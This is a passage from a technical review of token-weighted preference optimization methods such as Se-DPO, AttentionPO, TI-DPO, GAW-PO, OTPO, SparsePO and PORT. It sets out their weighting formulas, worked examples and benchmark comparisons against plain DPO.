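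The loop corrects itself when a token has moved in the wrong direction. If a chosen token has become less likely, a larger weight pushes its probability back up more strongly. The danger is greatest for irrelevant tokens that move in the direction that lowers the loss, such as the word "long" in a dataset where most of the wrong answers are also wordy. Dividing by the noise doesn't help with these tokens, because their rewards can be both large and stable.

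Se-DPO's normalization does not break this loop, because the weights in the example already average 1 throughout.

The other safeguard is a warm-up that keeps the weights at 1 for the first 4% of training. The policy has hardly changed by the time it starts to determine the weights, because the learning rate is still rising, as it does over the first 10% of steps before it declines. If the rise is linear, the first 4% of steps account for less than 2% of the learning rate summed over training. The table shows the effect of longer warm-ups on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

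| Share of training with equal weights | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| 4% (default) | 34.2 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| 20% | 31.2 | 31.5 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 32.1 | 32.5 | 25.2 |

Waiting until 20% of training was worse on all three measures than waiting until 4%, although it should have been safer if early mistakes were the main problem. The length-controlled score was the best of the four with no warm-up. The differences on Arena-Hard follow no clear pattern, and only the default setting did much better than DPO's 23.2. These results neither confirm the feedback loop nor show that the warm-up prevents it. Reassuringly, the tokens with the largest final weights were not the ones whose rewards fluctuated most in the last checkpoints.

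### Higher win rates and lower MT-Bench scores

Se-DPO and TGDPO use the same models, prompts and benchmarks. The next table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and average scores on MT-Bench, in that order. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM labeled the training pairs.

| Model and labels | DPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 / 8.0 | 43.9 / 34.3 / 8.0 | 47.2 / 42.6 / 7.4 |
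| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 / 8.2 | 42.5 / 40.5 / 7.9 | 50.6 / 43.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 / 7.9 | 35.8 / 25.4 / 8.1 | 34.2 / 28.8 / 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 / 8.0 | 43.0 / 30.7 / 8.1 | 44.4 / 29.6 / 7.9 |

On the larger model, Se-DPO won clearly on the first two benchmarks. A lower $\beta$ does not explain this, since DPO also used 0.01 there. Length does not fully explain it either. In the ArmoRM setting, Se-DPO's answers were about 20% longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was still higher, at 47.4% compared with 38.2%. On the two smaller models, the comparison is less direct because Se-DPO used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, while the baseline scores are the same as those in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

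*Se-DPO* attributes the gains to updating the weights throughout training, because a version that computed them only once, at the end of the warm-up, barely improved on DPO. But those fixed weights came from a policy that had hardly begun to learn. TGDPO is a fairer example of fixed weights because its rewards come from a finished DPO run, and it closed part of the gap between DPO and Se-DPO.

On the larger model, the MT-Bench scores fell by 0.6 and 1.3 points, to below the 7.9 it scored before any preference training. These drops are large, since most methods differ by only a tenth or two of a point on this benchmark. In the PairRM setting, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on math. Without the same breakdown for DPO, it is unclear how much of this weakness is specific to Se-DPO.

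SePO was also weaker at math and coding, and the upper limit on log-ratios may have affected both methods. A correct number cannot receive a large positive reward if the reference model already gave it a high probability, so a method that favors high-reward tokens in the chosen response will tend to give that number little or no weight.

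## Weights from attention, gradients, matching and learned masks

A token's weight can come from an estimate of its reward, but also from the model's attention or gradients, a comparison of the two responses, a small network trained alongside the policy, or the token's probability relative to others in the batch. These alternatives mostly avoid training a second language model. But each measures something other than relevance to the preference, so it can give weight to the wrong tokens.

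| Method | What sets a token's weight | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionPO | Attention to the token when the reference model judges the pair | Two forward passes per pair |
| TI-DPO | The token's effect on the model's last prediction, plus its position | About twice the training time |
| GAW-PO | Overlap between the token's gradient and the gradients of chosen responses | 63 GPU-hours before training |
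| OTPO | Distances between hidden states in the two responses | No extra model |
| AAO | Similar tokens in the other response | A comparison of input embeddings |
| SparsePO | A mask learned during training | A small network |
| PORT | Ranks of token probabilities within the batch | Ranking probabilities that training already computes |

A forward pass computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass computes gradients, which usually takes longer.

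### Attention from a judge's verdict

Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. At each layer, every earlier token receives a share of the attention, and the shares add up to 1. In AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues show the reference model a prompt and both responses, without the preference label, and ask for a single letter naming the better response. The share of attention from that letter to each response token sets the token's weight.

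They do this twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and average the results. They use only the last layer and average over its attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. If $a_t$ is a token's share after scaling the shares in its response to add up to 1, its weight is

$$w_t = |y|\,a_t$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The weights therefore average 1.

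Models attend heavily to the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. In one of the two models tested, the first token received 12.6% of the attention and the second token only 3.4%. To correct for this, AttentionPO resets the first token's share to $1/|y|$ in responses of at least five tokens.

The resulting weights are very uneven. For the same model, the chosen responses average 269 tokens, and the largest share held by a single token in a response averages 12.4%. In a response of average length, that share is a weight of about 33. If the token gradients were equal in size and unrelated in direction, the typical spread of these weights would make the gradients' weighted sum about five times as long as with equal weights. AttentionPO therefore changes the size of the updates as well as their distribution across tokens.

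Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Llama-3-8B base model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so the scores are not comparable with those in other tables.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
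|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| TI-DPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
| OTPO | 24.2 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 52.1 |

AttentionPO beat DPO by 11 to 12 points in two columns and trailed it by one or two points in the others. The base model's answers on Arena-Hard averaged 1,157 tokens with AttentionPO and 921 with DPO, and the extra length may explain part of its gain there.

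The best evidence that the attention weights contain useful information comes from swapping them between models. When the base model was trained with weights from the stronger Instruct model, its scores on the two benchmarks rose to 27.0 and 58.2. When the Instruct model was trained with the base model's weights, its scores fell to 48.5 and 45.7, both below DPO. The loss was the same each time, so the source of the weights mattered, although the two models' weights also differ in how concentrated they are.

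Attention can mislead by concentrating on words that look like verdicts. For the base model, seven of the ten most heavily weighted tokens were words such as "Yes", "True" and "Neutral", in both chosen and rejected responses. Some of these probably come from very short answers, where one word gets a large share of the attention and may well decide the preference. But if a long answer begins with a correct "Yes" and goes wrong later, attention to "Yes" takes weight away from the error. The method also uses the attention even when the model's verdict disagrees with the label.

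Researchers still dispute whether attention explains a model's decisions, and Huang and colleagues do not assume that it does. They also asked the Instruct model to split each response into phrases and rate their importance from 1 to 5. It often failed to reproduce the text accurately, which left about 10,000 usable pairs out of 60,000. Training on these for five epochs instead of one still gave 58.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.4 on Arena-Hard, so attention may not be the best way to use the model's own judgment.

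### Which inputs affect the last prediction

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, use a different kind of gradient from the one that trains the model. (This is not the group behind SePO.) In their method, TI-DPO, the gradient shows how much a prediction would change if one input token changed slightly. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers $e_i$, its embedding. The raw importance of token $i$ is

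$$I_i = \Big\| \nabla_{e_i} \max_v z_v \Big\|_1$$

where $z$ holds the logits at the last position of the response. The largest logit belongs to the token that the model thinks most likely to come next.

The weight combines this importance with a bell curve over positions:

$$w_i = \lambda\,\frac{I_i}{\sum_j I_j} + (1-\lambda)\,P_i, \qquad P_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{i - T/2}{T/4}\Big)^2\right)$$

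Here $T$ is the length of the response and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The curve peaks in the middle and falls to about 14% of its peak at either end. Yang and colleagues chose this shape because language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts. D2PO instead gives the most weight to the opening.

TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss, which compares three items instead of two. During training, the policy generates a third response, called the anchor. If $a_t$ is a token's log-ratio in the anchor, and $a_t^w$ and $a_t^l$ are the log-ratios at the same position in the chosen and rejected responses, the added loss is

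$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_t (a_t - a_t^w)^2 - \sum_t (a_t - a_t^l)^2 + \alpha\Big)$$

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one by at least $\alpha$. With anchor log-ratios of 1 and 0, chosen log-ratios of 1 and 1, and rejected log-ratios of −1 and 0, the two sums are 1 and 4, so the loss is zero for any $\alpha$ up to 3. Closeness depends only on the log-ratios, so two responses with opposite meanings could count as identical.

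The importance score has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues want to find tokens that strongly affect the reward, but the gradient measures how tokens affect the model's last prediction. After "A marathon is 52 kilometres long", the model probably predicts a full stop, and changing "long" could affect that prediction far more than changing "52". The calculation also treats each response separately, so the score can't reflect the different number in the other response.

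The published examples look better than this reasoning would suggest, though there are only three. In the one about a headache, the most heavily weighted words in the chosen response include "promptly" and "attention", and those in the rejected response include "painkillers" and "casually".

TI-DPO averaged 62.3 across six benchmarks and three models, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 61.1 for TIS-DPO. An ablation with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggests that the weights contributed to this gain. The reliability score was 86.8 with the full method, 83.0 without the triplet loss, 80.0 with equal weights and 78.0 with random weights.

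The gradients look less useful when $\lambda$ is varied. At $\lambda = 0$, where the weights depend only on position, the model scored 79.8 on GSM8K and 80.8 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The best scores at any $\lambda$ were 81.0 and 82.0. Plain DPO scored 79.0 and 78.0 with what appears to be the same model, so most of the gain on IFEval did not require the gradients.

The theoretical argument that TI-DPO lowers variance and produces a better policy assumes that most tokens are pure noise and that the method gives them small weights, which the experiments need to show. Huang and colleagues tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ when they trained TI-DPO on their own data, but it barely improved on the starting models.

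### Protecting tokens that the chosen response needs

Lowering the probability of a rejected token also lowers the probability of the chosen response if their gradients have a positive inner product. GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, therefore reduces the penalty on such tokens. For example, a correct intermediate calculation in a rejected answer should not lose probability just because the final answer was wrong.

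For each chosen response, the method uses the confidence-adjusted direction described earlier. If $g_i$ is the gradient of a chosen token's log-probability and $p_i$ is its confidence, the direction is

$$g^+_{\text{pair}} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{2(1-p_i)}$$

Averaging these directions over all the pairs in the dataset gives $g^+_{\text{global}}$, which represents what chosen responses have in common. For a rejected token with gradient $g_t$, the score and weight are

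$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\; \langle g_t, g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|}\right)$$

where the maximum in the denominator runs over the tokens of the same rejected response. A token receives protection if it aligns with either direction. Chosen tokens all keep a weight of 1.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, the paired direction is (2, 1) and the dataset-wide direction is (1, −1). The table shows three hypothetical rejected tokens.

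| Rejected token | Gradient | Paired product | Dataset-wide product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, also in the chosen response | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Useful in other chosen responses | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Error | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.58 |

The formula divides each score by the largest absolute score, so the weight lies between $\sigma(-1)$ and $\sigma(1)$, or 0.27 and 0.73. The most heavily penalized token gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the most protected one, a smaller difference than in methods that give some tokens zero weight.

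The weights also roughly halve the total penalty on the rejected response, since they average 0.489. The gradients from the two responses therefore no longer cancel on a shared opening, and training makes the opening more likely. Setting every rejected weight to 0.489 would have the same effect, without using gradients to calculate the weights.

### A low-rank probe makes the gradients affordable

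A model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion gradient entries for each token, which is too many to compute and compare over a whole dataset. Dutulescu and colleagues measure the gradients in a much smaller space, using a technique called PiSSA. It splits each weight matrix $W$ of the network into its main components and a remainder:

$$W = BA + W_{\text{rest}}$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ contain the 64 largest components, and $W_{\text{rest}}$ stays frozen. The split leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the method needs gradients only for the roughly 160 million entries of $B$ and $A$, or 2% of the model. It uses these matrices only as a probe and never trains them. The later DPO run updates the whole model.

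The method also avoids computing each rejected token's gradient separately. The inner product of a token's gradient with a direction $v$ is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes for a small step along $v$. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate for every token of a response in one pass. Each pair therefore needs one ordinary backward pass for the chosen direction and two forward-mode passes, one for each direction in the score.

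Calculating GAW-PO's weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 hours of computing on H200 GPUs, while one training run took about 40. The weights come from the model before preference training and stay fixed, so many runs can reuse them. For a single run, GAW-PO takes about two and a half times as much computing as DPO. It averaged about one point higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks.

### When gradient alignment misleads

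In the published examples, the largest weights tend to fall where an error begins. One prompt asked for plain JSON, but the rejected response put it inside a code block. The marker that opened the block received a large weight, and the marker that closed it received a smaller one. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

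GAW-PO has more trouble with confident mistakes, because it corrects for the model's confidence in chosen tokens but not in rejected ones. If the model is confident about a wrong "52", that token has a small gradient, so its score tends to be close to zero and its weight close to 0.5, whatever the gradient's direction. A less predictable word such as "long" can receive a much more extreme weight. A single token with a very large score also pushes the other weights in its response toward 0.5.

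Alignment can even have the wrong sign. At the first position where the responses differ, the inner product of the two logit gradients is

$$\langle e_r - p,\; e_c - p\rangle = \sum_v p_v^2 - p_c - p_r$$

With $p_c = 0.6$, $p_r = 0.3$ and a third token at 0.1, the inner product is −0.44, so the rejected token conflicts with the chosen one, as it should. If the third token instead has a probability of 0.9, and the chosen and rejected tokens have 0.06 and 0.04, the inner product is +0.72, because raising the probability of either token mainly lowers that of the third. If this position dominated the score, GAW-PO would protect the rejected token even though it was wrong.

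### Several preferred directions

One average direction may be too crude for a dataset that mixes coding, mathematics and conversation. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore tried dividing the chosen gradients into $K$ clusters. They compressed each gradient to 1,000 numbers, grouped the gradients by direction, and recomputed each cluster's average $c_k$ in the full probe space. The score becomes

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\; \max_k \langle g_t, c_k\rangle\big)$$

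This requires $K+1$ forward-mode passes instead of two.

| | One average | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 benchmarks | 47.8 | 46.6 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 75.4 | 63.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Tokens whose score comes from the paired direction | 79% | 67% | 63% | 53% |

Four or eight clusters made almost no difference, and nearly all of the drop with two clusters came from HumanEval+. The last row shows that the clusters often determine the score, partly because of how the formula is built. The dataset-wide direction is a weighted average of the cluster directions, so the highest inner product with any cluster direction is never lower than the inner product with the average. Clustering can therefore raise a token's score before the final scaling but never lower it, even if the clusters are meaningless.

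### Matching tokens between the responses

A simpler way to find shared content is to look for tokens in one response that resemble tokens in the other. Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO) does this with input embeddings. As Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, AAO gives a lower weight to any token that closely matches one in the other response. The aim is to stop DPO from raising the probability of the same content in one response and lowering it in the other.

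The comparison takes little compute because a token's input embedding is an entry in a table, but that entry is the same wherever the token occurs. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs two dogs have, the chosen response is "2 × 4 = 8" and the rejected response is "2 × 2 = 4". The token "4" has the same embedding in both responses, although it is the number of legs per dog in the first and the final answer in the second.

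| Token in the rejected response | Correct? | Exact match in the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (number of dogs) | Yes | 2 |
| × | Yes | × |
| 2 (legs per dog) | No | 2 |
| = | Yes | = |
| 4 (total) | No | 4 |

Every token in the rejected response, including both errors, also occurs in the chosen one. The second "2" matches the number of dogs, and the wrong total matches the correct number of legs. AAO would therefore reduce the weight of the errors as much as the weight of the correct tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues point out a similar case, in which a wrong "2" in one answer matches a correct "2" elsewhere in the other. The method can also apply the full penalty to a correct statement if its wording is unusual and has no close match.

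In their own comparison, AAO had a slightly lower average score than plain DPO, but they fixed two similarity thresholds that AAO normally learns with a small network.

Hidden states are a better basis for matching because they depend on the preceding text. OTPO, another method from 2025, derives its weights from the Euclidean distances between tokens' hidden states, according to Huang and colleagues. "OT" stands for optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of mass.

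Optimal transport can compare two responses by assigning each token a small amount of mass and moving that mass from one response's tokens to the other's. The distance between two tokens is the distance between their hidden states, so the plan with the smallest total distance, weighted by the mass moved, tends to match tokens with similar hidden states. For "The total is 12." and "The total is 13.", the shared opening matches at zero distance because its hidden states are identical. Comparing two responses of 300 tokens each requires 90,000 distances, but no additional language model.

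The two meanings of "2" in the example about dogs would have different hidden states, because the model processes them after different text. But "12" and "13" are both numbers in the same place in the same sentence, so their hidden states may be close even though the difference between them decides the preference. The hidden states of two correct statements in different words may be further apart than those of "12" and "13".

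OTPO had mixed results in experiments by Huang and colleagues. It beat DPO by almost 8 points on Arena-Hard with the base model but lost to it by 1.4 points with the Instruct model. On AlpacaEval 2, it led by one to two points after correction for length.

### Learned masks for rewards and KL

*SparsePO* leaves the choice of tokens to training. It builds on TDPO and gives the log-ratios and the KL divergences separate masks. If $a_t$ is a token's log-ratio and $D_t$ is the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's predictions at that position, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u - \delta)$ with

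$$u = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} m^u_t\,a_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} m^u_t\,a_t\Big], \qquad \delta = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \in y_l} m^d_t\,D_t - \sum_{t \in y_w} m^d_t\,D_t\Big]$$

The published formula has the two sums in $\delta$ in the opposite order. This is probably a sign error, because the derivation follows TDPO's.

The reward mask $m^u$ sets how much a token counts toward the preference, and the KL mask $m^d$ sets how much the divergence at that position counts. The idea is that only some tokens need to stay close to the reference model, so the policy can vary its wording elsewhere. The two masks can also be identical.

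A small network computes each mask from the reference model's hidden states. At each layer $l$, it multiplies the hidden state $h^{(l)}_t$ by learned weights, and it then combines the layers:

$$m_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l v_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h^{(l)}_t \cdot w^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many tokens can have a mask of exactly zero. A second version, MaPO, uses a mask that isn't learned. It averages the reference model's internal activations at each token, scales the result within the response, and uses it as a single mask for both terms.

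The main test of the masks was training GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At first, about 80% of tokens had a reward mask of zero, but this share fell during training, in some runs to 20%. The network may have started with the most informative words and gradually added others. The result gives only limited support to the idea that a few tokens are enough, because in some runs the mask ended up keeping most tokens.

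The learned masks let the policy move much further from the reference model than other methods did. But at moderate distances, MaPO got higher rewards than DPO and was among the best methods, so learning the mask was not clearly an advantage. Across several tasks, *SparsePO* reports gains over other preference methods of up to two points on reasoning.

Like other learned weights, a mask can lower the loss without improving the policy, for example by dropping a token from the chosen response that has become less likely. This is hard to reverse because ReLU passes no gradient when its output is zero, so that token's mask can change only through updates for other tokens. With high $\beta$, both masks became very sparse and the policy learned much less.

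This problem would be worse if the mask network had information about whether a token came from the chosen or the rejected response, because the mask could then keep the tokens that increase the margin and drop the rest. An early version with separate networks for chosen and rejected responses overfitted, and the final method uses the same network for both.

### Probability ranks and mislabeled pairs

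In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the TGDPO group) use token weights to make DPO less sensitive to wrong labels. If an annotator picks the wrong response, DPO pushes every token in the pair in the wrong direction. They try to detect such errors from the policy's own probabilities.

At each training step, the method ranks all the response tokens in the batch by probability. Let $F$ be the share of the batch's tokens that have a lower probability than a given token. PORT compares the tokens at the same position in the two responses and gives both of them the weight

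$$w_t = \gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$. If the rejected token ranks above 90% of the batch and the chosen token above 20%, the gap is 0.7 and the weight is 1.22. If the ranks are reversed, the weight is 1.85. The rule reads a surprisingly likely rejected token as a sign that the label may be wrong. (A figure caption in the paper gives the exponent the opposite sign, which would reverse the rule.)

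The weights can range from 1.11 to 2.02, so they are all larger than in plain DPO, and their overall effect resembles raising $\beta$ by about half. A run with every weight at 1.5 would show how much of the benefit comes from this overall increase.

The rule is an approximation to a theoretical one. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far label noise shifts the gradient from its value on clean data. If $\eta$ is the probability that a pair's label is wrong and $\delta_t$ is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one at position $t$, the weights that minimize the bound are

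$$w_t \propto e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|}$$

Tokens with unreliable labels and large gradients should therefore count less. But $\eta$ is unknown during training, and computing a gradient for each token takes a lot of compute, so PORT uses the gap in ranks instead.

Over 8,752 tokens, this gap correlated at 0.45 with the gradient size multiplied by a simulated error rate, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that product. The analysis also assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but the swap reverses the sign of the gap.

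In the experiments, 30% of the labels in the AlpacaFarm dataset were deliberately reversed. Llama-2-7B reached a GPT-judged win rate of 67.6% with PORT, against 56.8% with DPO and 64.8% with SamS, a method that selects whole training examples. With Qwen3-4B, the win rates were 53.6% for PORT, 53.8% for SamS and 46.3% for DPO.

PORT also lost less as the noise increased. The next table gives the share of safe responses after training on Anthropic's HH data.

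| Labels reversed | DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The method needs neither an extra backward pass nor large batches. In a test with a small Qwen model, the win rate was 39.1% with one pair per batch, 42.8% with four and 44.3% with sixteen.

PORT cannot distinguish a labeling error from a model error. If the label is correct but the policy strongly prefers the rejected token "52" to the chosen token "42", the rejected token has the higher rank, so PORT reduces the weight where the model most needs correction. In plain DPO, by contrast, the pair factor is largest for pairs the policy ranks badly.

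In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues divided 128 pairs into two groups by how clearly the untrained policy separated the chosen response from the rejected one. A reward model agreed with the labels for 83% of the clearly separated pairs but only 59% of the others. Over 30 training steps, DPO's loss fell about equally in both groups, while PORT's fell much faster for the clearly separated pairs. Learning more slowly from the less clearly separated pairs is useful if their labels are often wrong, but it also delays learning from difficult pairs with correct labels.

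Like TBPO, PORT also compares unrelated words when the wording differs. In the marathon pair, it compares the correct "42" with "is", which is easy to predict and probably has the higher rank, so the method treats an ordinary verb as evidence against the label and reduces the weight on the correct number.

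## Whether token weighting improves on plain DPO

Papers that introduce a token-weighting method usually report that it beats DPO, but the gains are hard to compare across papers because plain DPO's score also varies. *Se-DPO* and Saini and colleagues both report results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on ArmoRM-labeled pairs with $\beta = 0.01$. *Se-DPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while Saini and colleagues report 50.4%. That difference is larger than the gain either paper reports for its own method. Tests that run several methods on the same model and data give better evidence.

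### Eleven benchmarks with OLMo 3

Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, with eight preference methods on about 209,000 pairs. They tested each method on 11 benchmarks of math, reasoning, coding and question answering, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table also gives individual scores for BBH (hard reasoning tasks), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

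| Method | Average of 11 | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 31.5 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.9 | 20.9 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | 45.5 | 21.1 | 32.1 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.1 | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.5 | 21.4 | 33.3 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.3 | 21.9 | 34.1 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

Two of the three earlier token-weighting methods did worse than DPO. If errors on different benchmarks are independent, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.2 points, so TIS-DPO's lead of 0.32 over DPO could be chance, but GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 is too large to be. BBH and LiveCodeBench account for 7.8 of the net 10.7 points that GAW-PO gains over DPO across the 11 benchmarks. On GPQA, the model scored lower after GAW-PO than it had before preference training.

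The learning rates also differed. GAW-PO used $10^{-5}$, while DPO, TIS-DPO and AAO used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, following the recipe for the DPO stage of the released OLMo 3 Instruct model. When Dutulescu and colleagues later ran DPO at the higher rate, it performed much like GAW-PO at high values of $\beta$. Much of GAW-PO's lead in the table could therefore come from its higher learning rate.

Some of the competing methods were also modified. TI-DPO ran without its triplet loss, and AAO used fixed thresholds. TIS-DPO's weights were normalized within each response, which removes the extra weight that the original method can give to chosen responses as a whole.

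### Chat benchmarks with a tuned beta

Saini and colleagues compared a different set of methods. They chose $\beta$ from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method except SimPO, which needs larger values, so their comparison is fairer to DPO than those in many papers. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
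|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.7 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |
| SimPO | 47.8 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 32.8 |
| TDPO | 49.9 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| SePO | 50.6 | 52.3 | 50.7 | 35.1 |
| SparsePO | 51.1 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| TGDPO | 51.4 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| ADPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 36.5 |

As in the OLMo comparison, the paper's own method ranked first. The other token-level methods mostly beat DPO, but by less than two points. TDPO roughly matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and Zhu and colleagues also found the two very close. The scores have uncertainties of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. If these are standard errors, ADPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is probably real, but most of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

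ADPO's first place depends on its frequency threshold. If it had masked 25 token types instead of 50, it would have ranked last on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama model. The test of TGDPO may also be unreliable, because Saini and colleagues describe TGDPO as a per-token KL regularizer. That description fits TDPO better than Zhu and colleagues' TGDPO, which takes its weights from an earlier DPO model.

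Rankings can also change between papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO trailed DPO by two points here but led it by almost eight in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Results from other groups

Independent replication would be the best test of token weighting, but most of the available outside tests come from groups with a competing method. One example is *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for therapeutic conversations with autistic children, where the model should not praise a wrong answer or go along when the child changes the subject. Its method doubles the weight of rejected tokens that differ from the chosen response and halves the weight of shared ones.

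Three models were trained on 912 pairs and tested on 182 prompts. An expert in autism intervention judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers without sycophancy.

| Method | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.4 | 64.8 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 79.7 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| SimPO | 85.2 | 84.6 | 79.1 |
| ConfPO | 72.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
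| OTPO | 78.6 | 82.4 | 91.2 |
| TD-DPO | 89.0 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

With 182 prompts, a score near 80% has a standard error of about three points, so OTPO was roughly level with DPO. ConfPO was clearly worse than DPO on at least two of the models. Lai and colleagues attribute this to ConfPO's choice of low-confidence tokens, which overlapped only about 60% with the sycophantic ones. On a second sycophancy dataset, ConfPO scored about the same as DPO (71.2% against 70.8%).

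The training data favored TD-DPO. A language model made each pair by changing as little of a response as possible, so the differences between the two responses often marked the error. Without the instruction to make minimal changes, TD-DPO's score with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 92.3% to 87.9% when GPT-4.1 was the judge, and OTPO overtook it with 89.0%.

The next table compares each method's lead over DPO in the paper that introduced it with its lead when another group ran it.

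| Method | Lead in its own paper | Lead in another group's test |
|---|---|---|
| TGDPO | 1.7 to 6.2 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.6 to 1.7 (AlpacaEval 2) |
| SePO | 1.4 to 6.6 (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.3 to 0.9 (AlpacaEval 2) |
| TI-DPO | 4.6 (six benchmarks) | −0.1 (11 benchmarks) |
| TIS-DPO | 22.3 (safe responses, Llama-2-7B) | 0.3 (11 benchmarks) |
| ConfPO | 4.0 to 5.2 (AlpacaEval 2) | −18.1 to −7.7 (no sycophancy) |

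Every method's lead over plain DPO was smaller in the outside test. The change of task must explain some of the decline, especially for TIS-DPO, whose largest gains were in safety. But the leads of TGDPO and SePO also shrank on AlpacaEval 2, which they had originally used, although their original figures come from different models and TGDPO's are raw win rates.

### What equal and random weights rule out

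Controls with equal or random weights help separate the effect of choosing the right tokens from the effect of changing the overall update size.

| Method | Measure | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Safe responses | 96.7% | 74.9% | 21% |
| GAW-PO | Average of 11 benchmarks | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| TI-DPO | Reliability | 86.8 | 80.0 | 78.0 |

Random weights did worse than equal weights every time, so making weights uneven does not help by itself.

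In Liu and colleagues' TIS-DPO experiment, the equal-weight control set every weight to 1 and kept the method's KL terms. It scored about the same as DPO's 74.4%, so those terms do not explain the gain. The random control is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe its weights as random numbers between the clamp limits of −0.5 and 1.5. If they used these numbers directly, about a quarter of the weights were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction. TIS-DPO's own weights are always positive, so the random control's 21% may reflect the harm from negative weights.

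Neither control matches TIS-DPO's balance of average weight between chosen and rejected responses. If the estimated log-ratios were spread evenly between the limits, TIS-DPO's weights would average 1.94 in chosen responses and 0.71 in rejected ones. A run that used those two averages as constant weights would show how much of the gain depends on identifying particular tokens.

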